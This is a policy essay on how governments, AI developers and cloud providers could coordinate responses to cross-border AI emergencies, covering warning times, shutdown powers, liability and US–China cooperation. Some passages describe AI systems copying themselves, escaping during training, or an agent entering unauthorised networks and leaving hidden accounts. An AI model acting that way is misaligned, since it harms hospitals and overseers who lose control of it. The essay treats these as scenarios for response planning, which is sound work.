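Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that is good at breaking into hospital computers, and they need 20 days to rent hardware and begin their attacks. The developer notices the theft on the first day. Its government then takes one day to assess the report and two to tell other countries.

| When the developer reports | Days left for hospitals abroad |
|---|---|
| After 15 days | 2 |
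| After 72 hours | 14 |
| After 24 hours | 16 |

A hospital could disconnect its most exposed systems in two days, and in two weeks it could install existing fixes and check that its backups work. Cutting the reporting time from 15 days to three gains 12 days. Once reporting takes three days, cutting it to one gains only two more, so the three days officials spend assessing and forwarding reports matter more.

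The warning also has to reach someone with the authority and the means to act on it. When the 2004 tsunami struck, most governments around the Indian Ocean lacked the means. A health ministry that does not know which hospitals run the vulnerable software would have much the same problem, even if it were warned on the first day.

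## What would a joint emergency response require?

A government that learns of a danger in time still needs someone with the power to contain it. Several organisations usually share that power, and some may be abroad.

### Who can stop what?

Developers can often act fastest, by suspending a model they host, returning to an earlier version or closing a customer's account. Google, for example, paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people in February 2024 after a problem with them emerged, as Zhang and colleagues recount. A cloud provider can cut off the computers a customer rents, and a network operator can block traffic or disconnect a hospital from the internet. Health authorities can trace and treat the sick, and central banks can lend to banks that run short of cash.

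| Danger | What could contain it | Where the power lies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | Stopping sales of materials; isolating and treating people | The suppliers' countries and every country with casualties |
| Cyberattack | Closing the attackers' accounts and rented computers; disconnecting and repairing targets | The developer's, cloud provider's and targets' countries |
| Loss of control | Stopping the model and the computers it runs on | The countries with the developer and its data centres, then any country a copy reaches |
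| Failure of critical systems | Returning to an earlier version; working by hand; emergency lending | The supplier's country and each country affected |

Suspending an AI model helps most while the harm still depends on the model. A faulty update stops doing damage when the supplier withdraws it, but someone who has already learned from a model how to make a pathogen no longer needs the model. Once a pathogen is released, hospitals, laboratories and health ministries have the powers needed to respond, including those in countries with no AI industry.

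Cloud companies could help respond to a loss of control over an AI system. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they watch their data centres for signs of a system copying itself and suspend the hardware it needs. If copies had reached five countries, all five would have to act, so this part of the response is a weakest-link problem.

Nobody can recall weights already downloaded, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Governments could also ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. Those steps would slow new users down but not affect someone who already has a copy and the machines to run it.

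### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

One government can get a hosted model shut off worldwide within hours. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

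The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right.

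Foreign users were told very little. Without warning, British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had built into their work, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. European governments, companies and research institutions had "no notice and no timeline for return", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). In its public statement, Anthropic said that the order existed, its other models still worked and it hoped to restore access soon. It could not describe the government's concern in detail because the letter had not done so.

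Governments had little more success. Britain spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. By Sunday the European Commission was still working out what the order meant for Europeans. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who called the models' cybersecurity risks "a shared challenge" and objected to emergency measures that discriminate against partners. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the agency still had no access (*EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, MLex, 2026).

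Americans got some access back first. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported. Anthropic had agreed to several conditions, including proactively looking for security risks and dealing with them, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described.

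The legal basis for the order was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If a government relies on improvised legal powers in an emergency, a court may remove them before the emergency is over.

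The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A writer for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected that it sorted people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed, so it did not address American cybercriminals. More than 80 security specialists at companies such as Nvidia and Adobe argued that the ban made it harder to find and fix software flaws. The episode is good evidence that the United States can switch off an American model everywhere, but there is no public evidence that doing so prevented any harm.

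Foreign governments still do not know what to expect next time. The Trump administration reportedly settled its voluntary framework for frontier models in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists as one unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

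### China's emergency system

Within one country, a higher authority can decide who responds to an emergency. China has organised its emergency management this way since the early 2000s, under a scheme called "One Plan, Three Systems". The three systems are the institutions, working procedures and laws that support the emergency plans. A county government normally deals with an emergency in its own area. If it affects two areas, the next government above them takes charge.

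The Emergency Response Law's four phases apply to earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics alike. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan added AI security incidents to the dangers that need monitoring and prevention. China's voluntary 2025 guide for generative AI services sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advises companies on what to do in each phase. Zhang and colleagues suggest further measures for catastrophic risks, including these:

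| Phase | Possible measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparation | Match safeguards to each level of dangerous ability; set up channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests and for systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Suspend or restrict the model; repair the fault; report it |
| Rebuilding | Investigate without assigning blame; revise safety policies; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

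Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. The system has had one small test, in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data. Regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Acting on the users makes sense when anyone can download the software.

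China's system is hard to extend across borders because no government has authority over two countries. If an emergency spread from China to Vietnam, nobody could take charge of both responses, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on who would do what.

### Exchanging plans before an emergency

AI companies have made few such agreements, according to Isaak Mengesha in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*. Their safety policies set out which dangerous abilities would trigger stronger safeguards and when the company would withhold a model. They include little on how the developer, its cloud provider and the authorities would work together if those safeguards failed. In a crisis, the people responsible might be discussing the most important decisions for the first time.

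Mengesha accepts that prevention should remain the priority, but doubts that even 99% reliability would be enough. If each of ten developers had a 99% chance of avoiding a serious failure in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure over ten years would be about 63%.

His remedy is for organisations to exchange "if-then" plans, including the reasoning behind them. Companies and governments that disagree about how likely a disaster is could still tell one another what they would do if it happened. A public authority would keep these plans in what he calls a Scenario Response Registry:

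1. An independent panel with changing membership writes the scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
3. The authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
4. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

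The third step could be especially valuable. Suppose a developer plans to suspend its model if attackers start to misuse it, while a hospital plans to use the same model to sort patients during a cyberattack. Each plan is sensible alone, but the hospital would lose the model just when it needed it, and neither organisation could discover this from its own plan.

Mengesha would reward good plans with access to public computing or government contracts. Companies might also put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. Some pressure of this kind seems necessary, because voluntary commitments don't always last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. But a bond could also push a company to carry out a plan that no longer suited the emergency. The registry would work most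 easily within one country, since an authority in California could not make a Kenyan hospital file a plan, and Kenya might not want California to hold that plan.

### Using the bodies that already exist

Chatham House argues for using existing international bodies, such as the Financial Stability Board, which already have members, staff and regular meetings. The Board's work on large banks is close to what Mengesha proposes. Since the 2008 crisis, it has asked the authorities in a global bank's home country to form a crisis group with authorities in the main countries where the bank operates, and to plan together for the bank's failure.

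The near-failure of Credit Suisse in March 2023 tested these arrangements. The Swiss authorities had a plan for winding the bank down and had discussed it with their foreign counterparts for years. When the bank was about to fail, they instead arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. Joint planning had given officials in several countries a shared understanding of the situation and a fallback plan, but the home government still made the decision. The Board's review that autumn called for better communication with authorities outside the core group.

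The Board could help if an AI failure stopped payments or threatened several banks, but its recommendations are not legally binding and its members come from only about two dozen countries and territories. The World Health Organization could help in an epidemic, and national computer emergency teams already help one another with cyberattacks. None of these bodies is responsible for getting a developer or cloud provider to stop an AI system. Existing bodies are therefore better placed to deal with the effects of an AI disaster than with its source, and a new arrangement might need to cover little more than the source.

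### Thirty hours in three countries

An invented case shows where a response could lose time. A company in Arden sells an AI agent that manages hospital computer networks, and runs it in a data centre in Belmar. Calder, a poorer country whose government has two cybersecurity specialists, bought the agent through a reseller. Calder's hospitals also use the agent to dispense drugs.

At midnight on a Friday, a faulty update makes the agent use the login details it holds to enter hospital networks it has no permission to access. It enters five at first, and the number doubles every two hours.

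| Hour | Networks entered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Staff in Calder notice odd logins and assume that the fault is local. |
| 2 | 10 | A hospital engineer in Belmar recognises an intrusion and calls the national cyber agency. |
| 3 | 14 | The agency traces the agent to the data centre but has no legal power to cut it off. It leaves a message on the company's helpline. |
| 6 | 40 | A company engineer hears the message and confirms the fault. |
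| 7 | 57 | Managers want to suspend the agent everywhere. A colleague warns that Calder's hospitals dispense drugs through it, but nobody knows whom to call there. |
| 9 | 113 | Arden's embassy reaches Calder's health minister. |
| 10 | 160 | The minister tells hospitals to switch to paper, which takes two hours. |
| 12 | 320 | The company suspends the agent. |
| 14 | 320 | Calder's specialists find that the agent opened hidden accounts on hospital machines, which are still open. Belmar offers engineers, but Calder's law bars foreigners from systems that hold patient records. |
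| 30 | 320 | The minister signs an exemption, and the engineers start work. |

Calder's hospitals return to normal on the fourth day, after postponing 600 operations and losing $20 million.

Missing contacts caused five hours of delay. The message waited on the helpline for three hours, and the company spent two hours looking for someone in Calder. These were the easiest delays to prevent, since a phone number and someone to answer it would have been enough.

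Legal authority is a harder problem. If Belmar's agency had had the legal power to order the data centre to cut off the agent, it might have stopped the spread at hour 3, with only 14 networks affected. But Calder's hospitals would have lost their drug system without warning. An agency with such a power also needs to know who depends on the service, and even the company did not fully know, because the reseller had dealt with Calder.

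A control less drastic than a full shutdown would have avoided the dilemma. In a read-only mode, hospitals could have seen their drug records, but the agent could not have logged in anywhere. If the company had answered at hour 3 and been able to switch the agent to this mode, the spread would have stopped by hour 4 at 20 networks, a sixteenth of the actual number. Calder could then have moved to paper before the full shutdown.

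Calder also waited 16 hours for technical help that Belmar was willing to give. An agreement that settles access to patient records in advance could follow the model of the 1986 nuclear assistance convention, which leaves the requesting government in charge on its own territory. Tran points to the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, through which European countries share rescue teams and equipment. Any country can ask it for help. Calder would still need its own people who knew its hospitals well enough to direct the foreign teams.

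### Rehearsals

A rehearsal could have exposed the missing phone number and the bar on foreign engineers months earlier. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a past incident and decide what they would do. But an exercise inside the company would probably have missed Calder's problems, because they arose between organisations that had never dealt with each other.

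Nuclear officials hold much larger exercises. In June 2025, the IAEA ran a 36-hour exercise in which more than 75 countries responded to a simulated accident at a Romanian nuclear power plant. Few of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had recently joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario.

An AI exercise would have to include the private companies that hold the most important powers, and it would be more realistic if it began without notice at midnight on a Friday. Organisers could measure how long it took to reach each person, restrict the model and get foreign engineers working, then repeat the exercise to see whether those times had fallen.

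### Who pays for the damage?

Calder's hospitals would struggle to recover their $20 million. They bought the agent from a reseller, its developer is in Arden, and the computers are in Belmar. Tran explains that such cases raise disputes over which country's courts and laws apply, and that the responsibility of a foreign developer further up the supply chain is unsettled. Insurers have begun to cover smaller losses, such as those from chatbots' false answers, but losses from a disaster could exceed what private insurers can pay.

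One solution is to follow international agreements on nuclear liability, which make a plant's operator responsible for an accident even if it was not at fault, and require it to carry insurance up to a limit. Victims therefore know whom to claim against and don't have to investigate the reactor's design. A similar rule could make the developer of a hosted model responsible for failures like the one in Calder. But such agreements bind only the countries that join them. The Soviet Union had not joined one before Chernobyl and paid no compensation abroad.

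Vaccine compensation schemes can pay victims without establishing who was at fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international fund, financed by a charge of 10 cents a dose, offered compensation to people in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious harm from vaccines supplied through the COVAX programme. A similar fund would suit harm from an open-weight model, where the person at fault may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

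A small charge on AI users would not cover a catastrophe. Ten cents a year from each of 500 million users would raise $50 million a year, enough for two emergencies like Calder's. A disaster that cost $1 billion, the threshold in California's law, would use up 20 years of payments. Governments would have to promise to cover the rest, as they sometimes do for nuclear accidents. Tran questions whether they should use public money to insure a private technology, since the case for doing so is less obvious than for vaccines. He also thinks that rivalry between countries makes a binding global scheme unlikely soon, and he proposes no specific design.

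Compensation could also improve decisions during the emergency. If the company had to pay for every operation the shutdown postponed, it might wait too long to act. If nobody paid, Calder would bear the cost of protecting hospitals in other countries. A fund could cover reasonable losses from the shutdown, while the developer remained liable for the fault that made it necessary.

### Would central coordination make things worse?

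A central office could delay everyone's response while it checked the facts. Suppose the company has to wait two hours for such an office to confirm the alarm before acting. In the better-prepared version of the case, the number of affected networks would grow from 20 to 40 during the wait. If each network costs $1 million to repair, waiting adds $20 million in repairs when the alarm is real, but avoids a needless interruption when it is false.

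| Immediate step | Cost if the alarm is false | Act without waiting if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent completely | $20 million | 50% |
| Switch it to read-only | $1 million | 5% |

These figures assume, in the central office's favour, that it catches every false alarm. Even so, an unconfirmed alarm with a 9% chance of being real, like those from the screening system earlier, would justify switching the agent to read-only at once, but not suspending it completely. The people closest to the problem should therefore be free to take reversible steps that cause little disruption, but should consult others before taking more disruptive ones. The delay from consultation does much less harm once the agent is read-only and the spread has stopped.

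The risk of spreading one mistake to everyone is harder to avoid. If Anthropic was right about Fable 5, a single misjudgement took a useful tool away for 19 days from users around the world, including people defending computer networks. However, one government would have made that mistake, acting without its partners. A hosted model can be shut off for everyone whether or not governments coordinate, and consulting other countries would at least give someone a chance to point out that hospitals depended on it.

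For measures within a country, a central office could share the evidence and leave the decision to national authorities, as the tsunami centres around the Indian Ocean do. Developers could also prepare ways to suspend a model for a single customer, country or function, although attackers blocked in one country might open accounts in another. If a worldwide suspension is necessary, a time limit could reduce the harm from a mistake. If the June order had been set to expire after three days unless officials renewed it and gave reasons, they would have had to reconsider it by 15 June.

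## Will governments cooperate, and what can they do if they do not?

The United States could put a time limit on its emergency orders on its own, but joint exercises and access for foreign engineers require other governments to agree. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, are both willing to talk about AI risks, but neither has accepted a binding international rule on them, and each belongs to AI bodies that don't include the other.

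### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then spoke against regulation, though reports differ on what kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out a strict American law, while opposing "globalist" regulation mainly means objecting to rules from abroad. "Globalist" fits Trump's record better, because in June his own administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

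Xi told Trump the same day that their countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) covers this in one sentence, between telecom fraud and Taiwan. Xi's message to the wider meeting, as IANS reports it, was mostly about expanding the use of AI in industry.

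The US and Chinese positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Neither leader seems to have proposed a binding rule in Shenzhen, and both had already accepted a channel for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. But days before the summit, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

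### What the international bodies can do about an incident

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first took place in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither has inspectors or the power to demand a company's records. The panel's yearly report could help governments agree on whether a type of incident is becoming more common, but it can't warn them about an attack that is spreading today. The international law professor Magliveras (2026) writes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody is discussing a UN treaty to regulate AI. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

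China has created its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (SESEC, 2026) soon listed 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement in November.

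WAICO's purposes include addressing AI risks collectively. Magliveras lists its functions, which are mainly to build skills, match suppliers of AI with buyers, coordinate standards and support open-source work. None mentions incidents. WAICO's council could set up an incident office, because it may create subsidiary bodies and can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so at first two countries could be enough to hold a meeting.

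The ten-member network of national testing institutes has the most relevant skills. If one institute found that a model gave dangerous help, the others could repeat the test in their own languages and confirm the result within days. But membership doesn't give an institute the right to test a company's model.

Of the two bodies, the United States belongs only to the testing network and China only to WAICO. Kenya is the only country in both. A Kenyan official might therefore be the first to notice that American and Chinese hospitals had reported the same fault, provided both bodies shared such reports and let her pass them on. The UN bodies include both powers but have no staff to answer an emergency call.

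*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a Geneva Graduate Institute study by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, describes AI governance as a set of overlapping institutions with no central authority. This leaves room to experiment, but it also lets a government take each question to whichever body is most likely to give the answer it wants. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), based on 714 international policy documents, recommends cooperation in particular areas over a comprehensive agreement on principles. That seems sensible for emergency contacts, but governments could settle the easy subjects and never reach the dangerous ones.

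### Four ways to act without broad agreement

Governments that can't get a broad agreement have at least four alternatives. No one has measured how well each would work, so the table gives rough judgements, which the following sections explain.

| Danger | US–China deal | Club of willing states | National resilience | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious pathogen | Some help: could keep dangerous weights private | Some help: could control members' DNA suppliers | Limited until a vaccine exists | Little help once weights are public |
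| Cyberattack | Little help: both governments hack | Strong: shared warnings and repairs | Strong | Some help: restricts hardware |
| Loss of control | Strong, if each can check the other | Weak without the frontier states | Weak | Some help: may delay a rival |
| Failure of critical systems | Little help to other countries | Strong | Strong | None, and a cut-off could cause one |

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

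A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the places where a frontier model could escape during training, since the two countries have most of the necessary computing power. It would also be much simpler to negotiate than a deal among 20 countries, which would involve 190 bilateral relationships instead of one. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a joint promise to withhold the weights of any model that could help someone make a pathogen would cover the releases that matter most.

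Each side would gain by secretly breaking such a deal if the other kept to it, so both would want proof that the other was complying. The wording could also hide a disagreement. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of their May summit and finds that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. Vague wording can help a summit succeed, but it would be dangerous in an agreement about when to raise an alarm.

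The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

A deal would do less to limit hacking, because neither government is likely to give up its own operations. Countries outside the deal would hear only what the two powers chose to tell them.

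### A club of willing states

Willing countries could form a club without those that refuse to join. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a version in 2023 in which an international body would check whether each country regulates AI developers adequately. If a country failed the check, members would refuse to sell it specialised chips or import products that used its AI. This would give outsiders a reason to join, as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol did.

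Even a club without the United States or China could have some leverage. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. But the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American military support and might not risk a trade dispute with Washington over AI safety.

Clubs are especially good at finding faults in products that many countries use. Suppose each country has a 20% chance of noticing a dangerous fault in a medical model within a week, independently of the others. If ten countries share what they find, the chance that at least one notices the fault is 89%, and with 20 countries it is 99%. A fairly small club can therefore get most of the benefit of a worldwide system, although these chances would be lower if all the members used the same inadequate test.

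A club of cooperating countries can't inspect a laboratory in a country that refuses to join. If an AI system escaped from such a laboratory, the club could only limit the damage. Members might also resent paying for warnings that protect everyone else, but withholding them to punish outsiders could let an attack spread back to the members.

### Each country for itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt even very capable tools. They doubt that governments can stop dangerous abilities from spreading for long, and argue that trying would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure could do more damage. They would rather spend on defences that work no matter who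 has the model, such as finding software flaws first and strengthening public health.

A government can justify spending on backup systems without settling how likely an AI catastrophe is. Suppose backup systems for a country's hospitals cost $10 million and would save $100 million in a long outage. If ordinary storms and equipment failures create a 12% chance of such an outage during the systems' lifetime, the systems would save $12 million on average, so they are worth buying even if AI adds no danger.

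This makes resilience the best of the four options against cyberattacks and failures in critical systems. But defences take time to build, and downloadable models match closed models' hacking skills within months. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that attacks will lag behind abilities because criminals also take time to adopt new tools. That is a fair point about ordinary criminals, but less so about a few capable ones, who could do great harm before most people had changed how they work.

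Resilience also costs poor countries proportionately more, and a government with two cybersecurity specialists can't check every hospital. No country can stockpile a vaccine against a new pathogen. Countries that choose resilience will still want warnings from abroad so they know which defence to use first.

### Cutting the links

Export controls do not require the target country's agreement. Advanced chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so a government that controls those companies can slow a rival's AI development. Supporters hope this gives safety researchers more time and leaves fewer places where a dangerous system could be trained. Bessent called America's lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne.

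*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains the source of this power. Global networks often run through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send payment instructions. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

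Through American AI companies, the US government can learn what foreign users ask AI models and can cut off their access. A company that hosts a model can often see what a foreign ministry asks it, and American courts can order the company to hand over its records. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut out foreign users.

Farrell and Newman expected countries under such pressure to look for ways around the hubs. This seems to be happening with chips. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, but Bessent saw few Chinese orders for it as China tries to build its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, the controls may still be slowing China down, but they will have less effect as its chips improve.

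The World Internet Conference argued in its 2025 report that export controls had failed to stop AI from spreading and had reduced countries' willingness to cooperate. Its Chinese members have an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the best Chinese open-weight models lag by only a short time, which shows that the controls haven't opened a wide gap, though the gap might have been smaller without them.

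Chip controls do little about models that people have already downloaded. Cutting other links can limit the spread of a failure, but it also cuts off help, as in the example of the banks that split into pairs. It may also cause the emergency it was meant to prevent, for instance if a hospital loses its AI supplier overnight.

The fear of leverage also affects the design of a warning system. If every country listed its hospitals' software in one central database, whoever controlled the database would have a list of targets. In a safer design, a central office would send out the names of faulty products. Each country would check its own records and report only that it had received the message, so the office wouldn't need to know which hospitals were vulnerable.

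### Countries that bear risks they did not create

People in countries without frontier developers can suffer from decisions their governments had no part in. A foreign company chooses when to release a model, and the company or its home government can withdraw it. A seat at a yearly meeting gives a country no say in those decisions, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

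Ebner and colleagues studied Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay, which have some of the most developed AI policies in Latin America. The region's public institutions depend heavily on foreign cloud providers, and it has no common AI framework, through the trade bloc Mercosur or otherwise. The African Union, by contrast, has begun to build one for its continent. Of the four Latin American countries, only Brazil appears on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

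A regional body can save poor countries a lot of money by running one emergency desk for all of them. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes at least five full-time staff. If each of the African Union's 55 members ran its own desk, they would need at least 275 people. A shared desk would need five for each language it covered, plus someone on call in each country. Latin American governments could share a desk without a treaty by paying one country's cyber agency to answer its neighbours' calls.

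The experts Ebner and colleagues consulted said the main barriers to acting early were conflicting interests and a lack of political priority, legal authority and technical knowledge. The study found that cooperation was most feasible in training, incident reporting and shared definitions of risk, because none of these requires governments to reveal sensitive details. These findings show what experts think governments would accept, but not that Africa's framework has made people there safer than people in Latin America, which has no such framework.

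Monitoring may bring its own dangers. A government asked to watch laboratories and cloud customers for signs of an attack could use the same tools against journalists or the opposition. Countries could limit this by monitoring a few things, such as orders for custom DNA or very large purchases of computing, and by requiring a judge's approval before officials looked at a named person. In return for taking part, they could ask for:

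- notice before a company or its home government withdraws a model that their hospitals or banks use;
- tests in their own languages, with their own staff able to correct the scoring;
- money for people who can act on a warning;
- a vote on which incidents everyone must report.

The notice and the tests would be a fairly small burden on the developers' countries. The vote would be harder to obtain because it would limit what powerful governments could decide alone.

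### Who would pay?

Suppose 120 countries each needed a ten-person incident team costing $1 million a year, or $120 million a year in total. Governments could split the cost by ability to pay, using their shares of the UN's regular budget, or by how much of the world's AI computing capacity each country has acquired since 2022.

| Payer | Share based on the UN budget | Share based on computing capacity |
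|---|---|---|
| United States | $26 million (22%) | $86 million (72%) |
| China | $24 million (20%) | $12 million (10%) |
| All other countries | $70 million (58%) | $22 million (18%) |

The second method would charge the countries where the largest systems run, which is closer to making those who create a risk pay for it. China would pay half as much as under the first method, and the United States more than three times as much. The US government would therefore probably prefer the first method, or refuse both. Computing capacity is also only a rough measure of danger, since data centres also use chips for low-risk services such as translation.

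WAICO plans to set its members' contributions as the Universal Postal Union does, by sorting countries into classes, with a separate class for the least developed. Magliveras adds that WAICO may accept money from companies and individuals if its council approves. A warning office that relied on gifts from AI companies might hesitate to report their failures, so a compulsory charge would be safer.

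In February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and computing power. That sum would pay for the 120 incident teams for 25 years, but the fund is mainly meant to spread AI's benefits. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to pay for safety abroad when a danger is a weakest-link problem, while for other dangers the case for paying depends more on fairness.

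### How could anyone check that countries comply?

Some promises are easy to check. A country can test whether another answers its emergency line at night by calling it at 3 a.m. Checking that companies report their incidents is harder, but auditors don't need to read everything. If a developer leaves out 10% of the incidents it should report, an auditor who picks 30 reportable incidents at random from the company's internal records has a 96% chance of finding at least one that it hid. This works only if the company kept records of its incidents and the auditor can see all of them.

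*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for binding treaties and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The chips needed for training come from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them and governments can withhold them. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, all below the 10^26 in California's law.

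Limits on the computing used to train models go out of date as developers learn to reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10^25 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^23 after three years, and an unchanged limit would no longer cover it. One proposal therefore has governments meet at least once a year to review the limit.

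Scholefield and colleagues propose letting an international network of testing institutes pause a model's development if the risks are unacceptable. The existing network has no such power, and the Trump administration would almost certainly refuse to grant it. Tests may also be too unreliable to settle a dispute. For example, a test of biology knowledge can probably identify models that know too little to help someone make a weapon, but a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

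### Does "shared" mean that nobody is responsible?

The governments best placed to reduce a risk could more easily avoid responsibility for it by calling it shared. If an American company's AI agent damages Kenyan hospitals, the US government could describe the damage as a global problem and offer Kenya a training course. Kenya would then pay to defend itself against a product it had neither built nor inspected.

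International law already has a principle that could prevent this. In the first half of the twentieth century, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, drifted into the American state of Washington and damaged crops and trees. An arbitration tribunal held that Canada was responsible for the smelter's conduct and had to make sure it stopped causing such harm. The 1992 UN climate convention applies the related idea of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that all countries should act, but those that contributed most to the problem and have the most money should do more.

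AI makes it harder to establish who caused a harm. The Trail smelter stayed in one place, and only its owner ran it. If someone in Belmar removes the safeguards from a model built in Arden and then attacks Calder from rented computers in another country, Arden can reasonably deny sole responsibility. It could still have to tell Calder whether the developer tested the model properly before publishing it. Calder's hospitals would have duties too, such as installing patches they had already received.

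Making the home state solely responsible for everything its companies' models do abroad would also give it a stronger reason to control who may use them. The June order showed how disruptive such control can be. Home states could instead accept narrower duties: to require testing, pass on warnings, give notice of shutdowns and make sure that victims can claim compensation.

A home state can begin these duties on its own. The United States, for example, could require its frontier developers to report an incident to every foreign government whose systems it affected, by the same deadline as for domestic reports.
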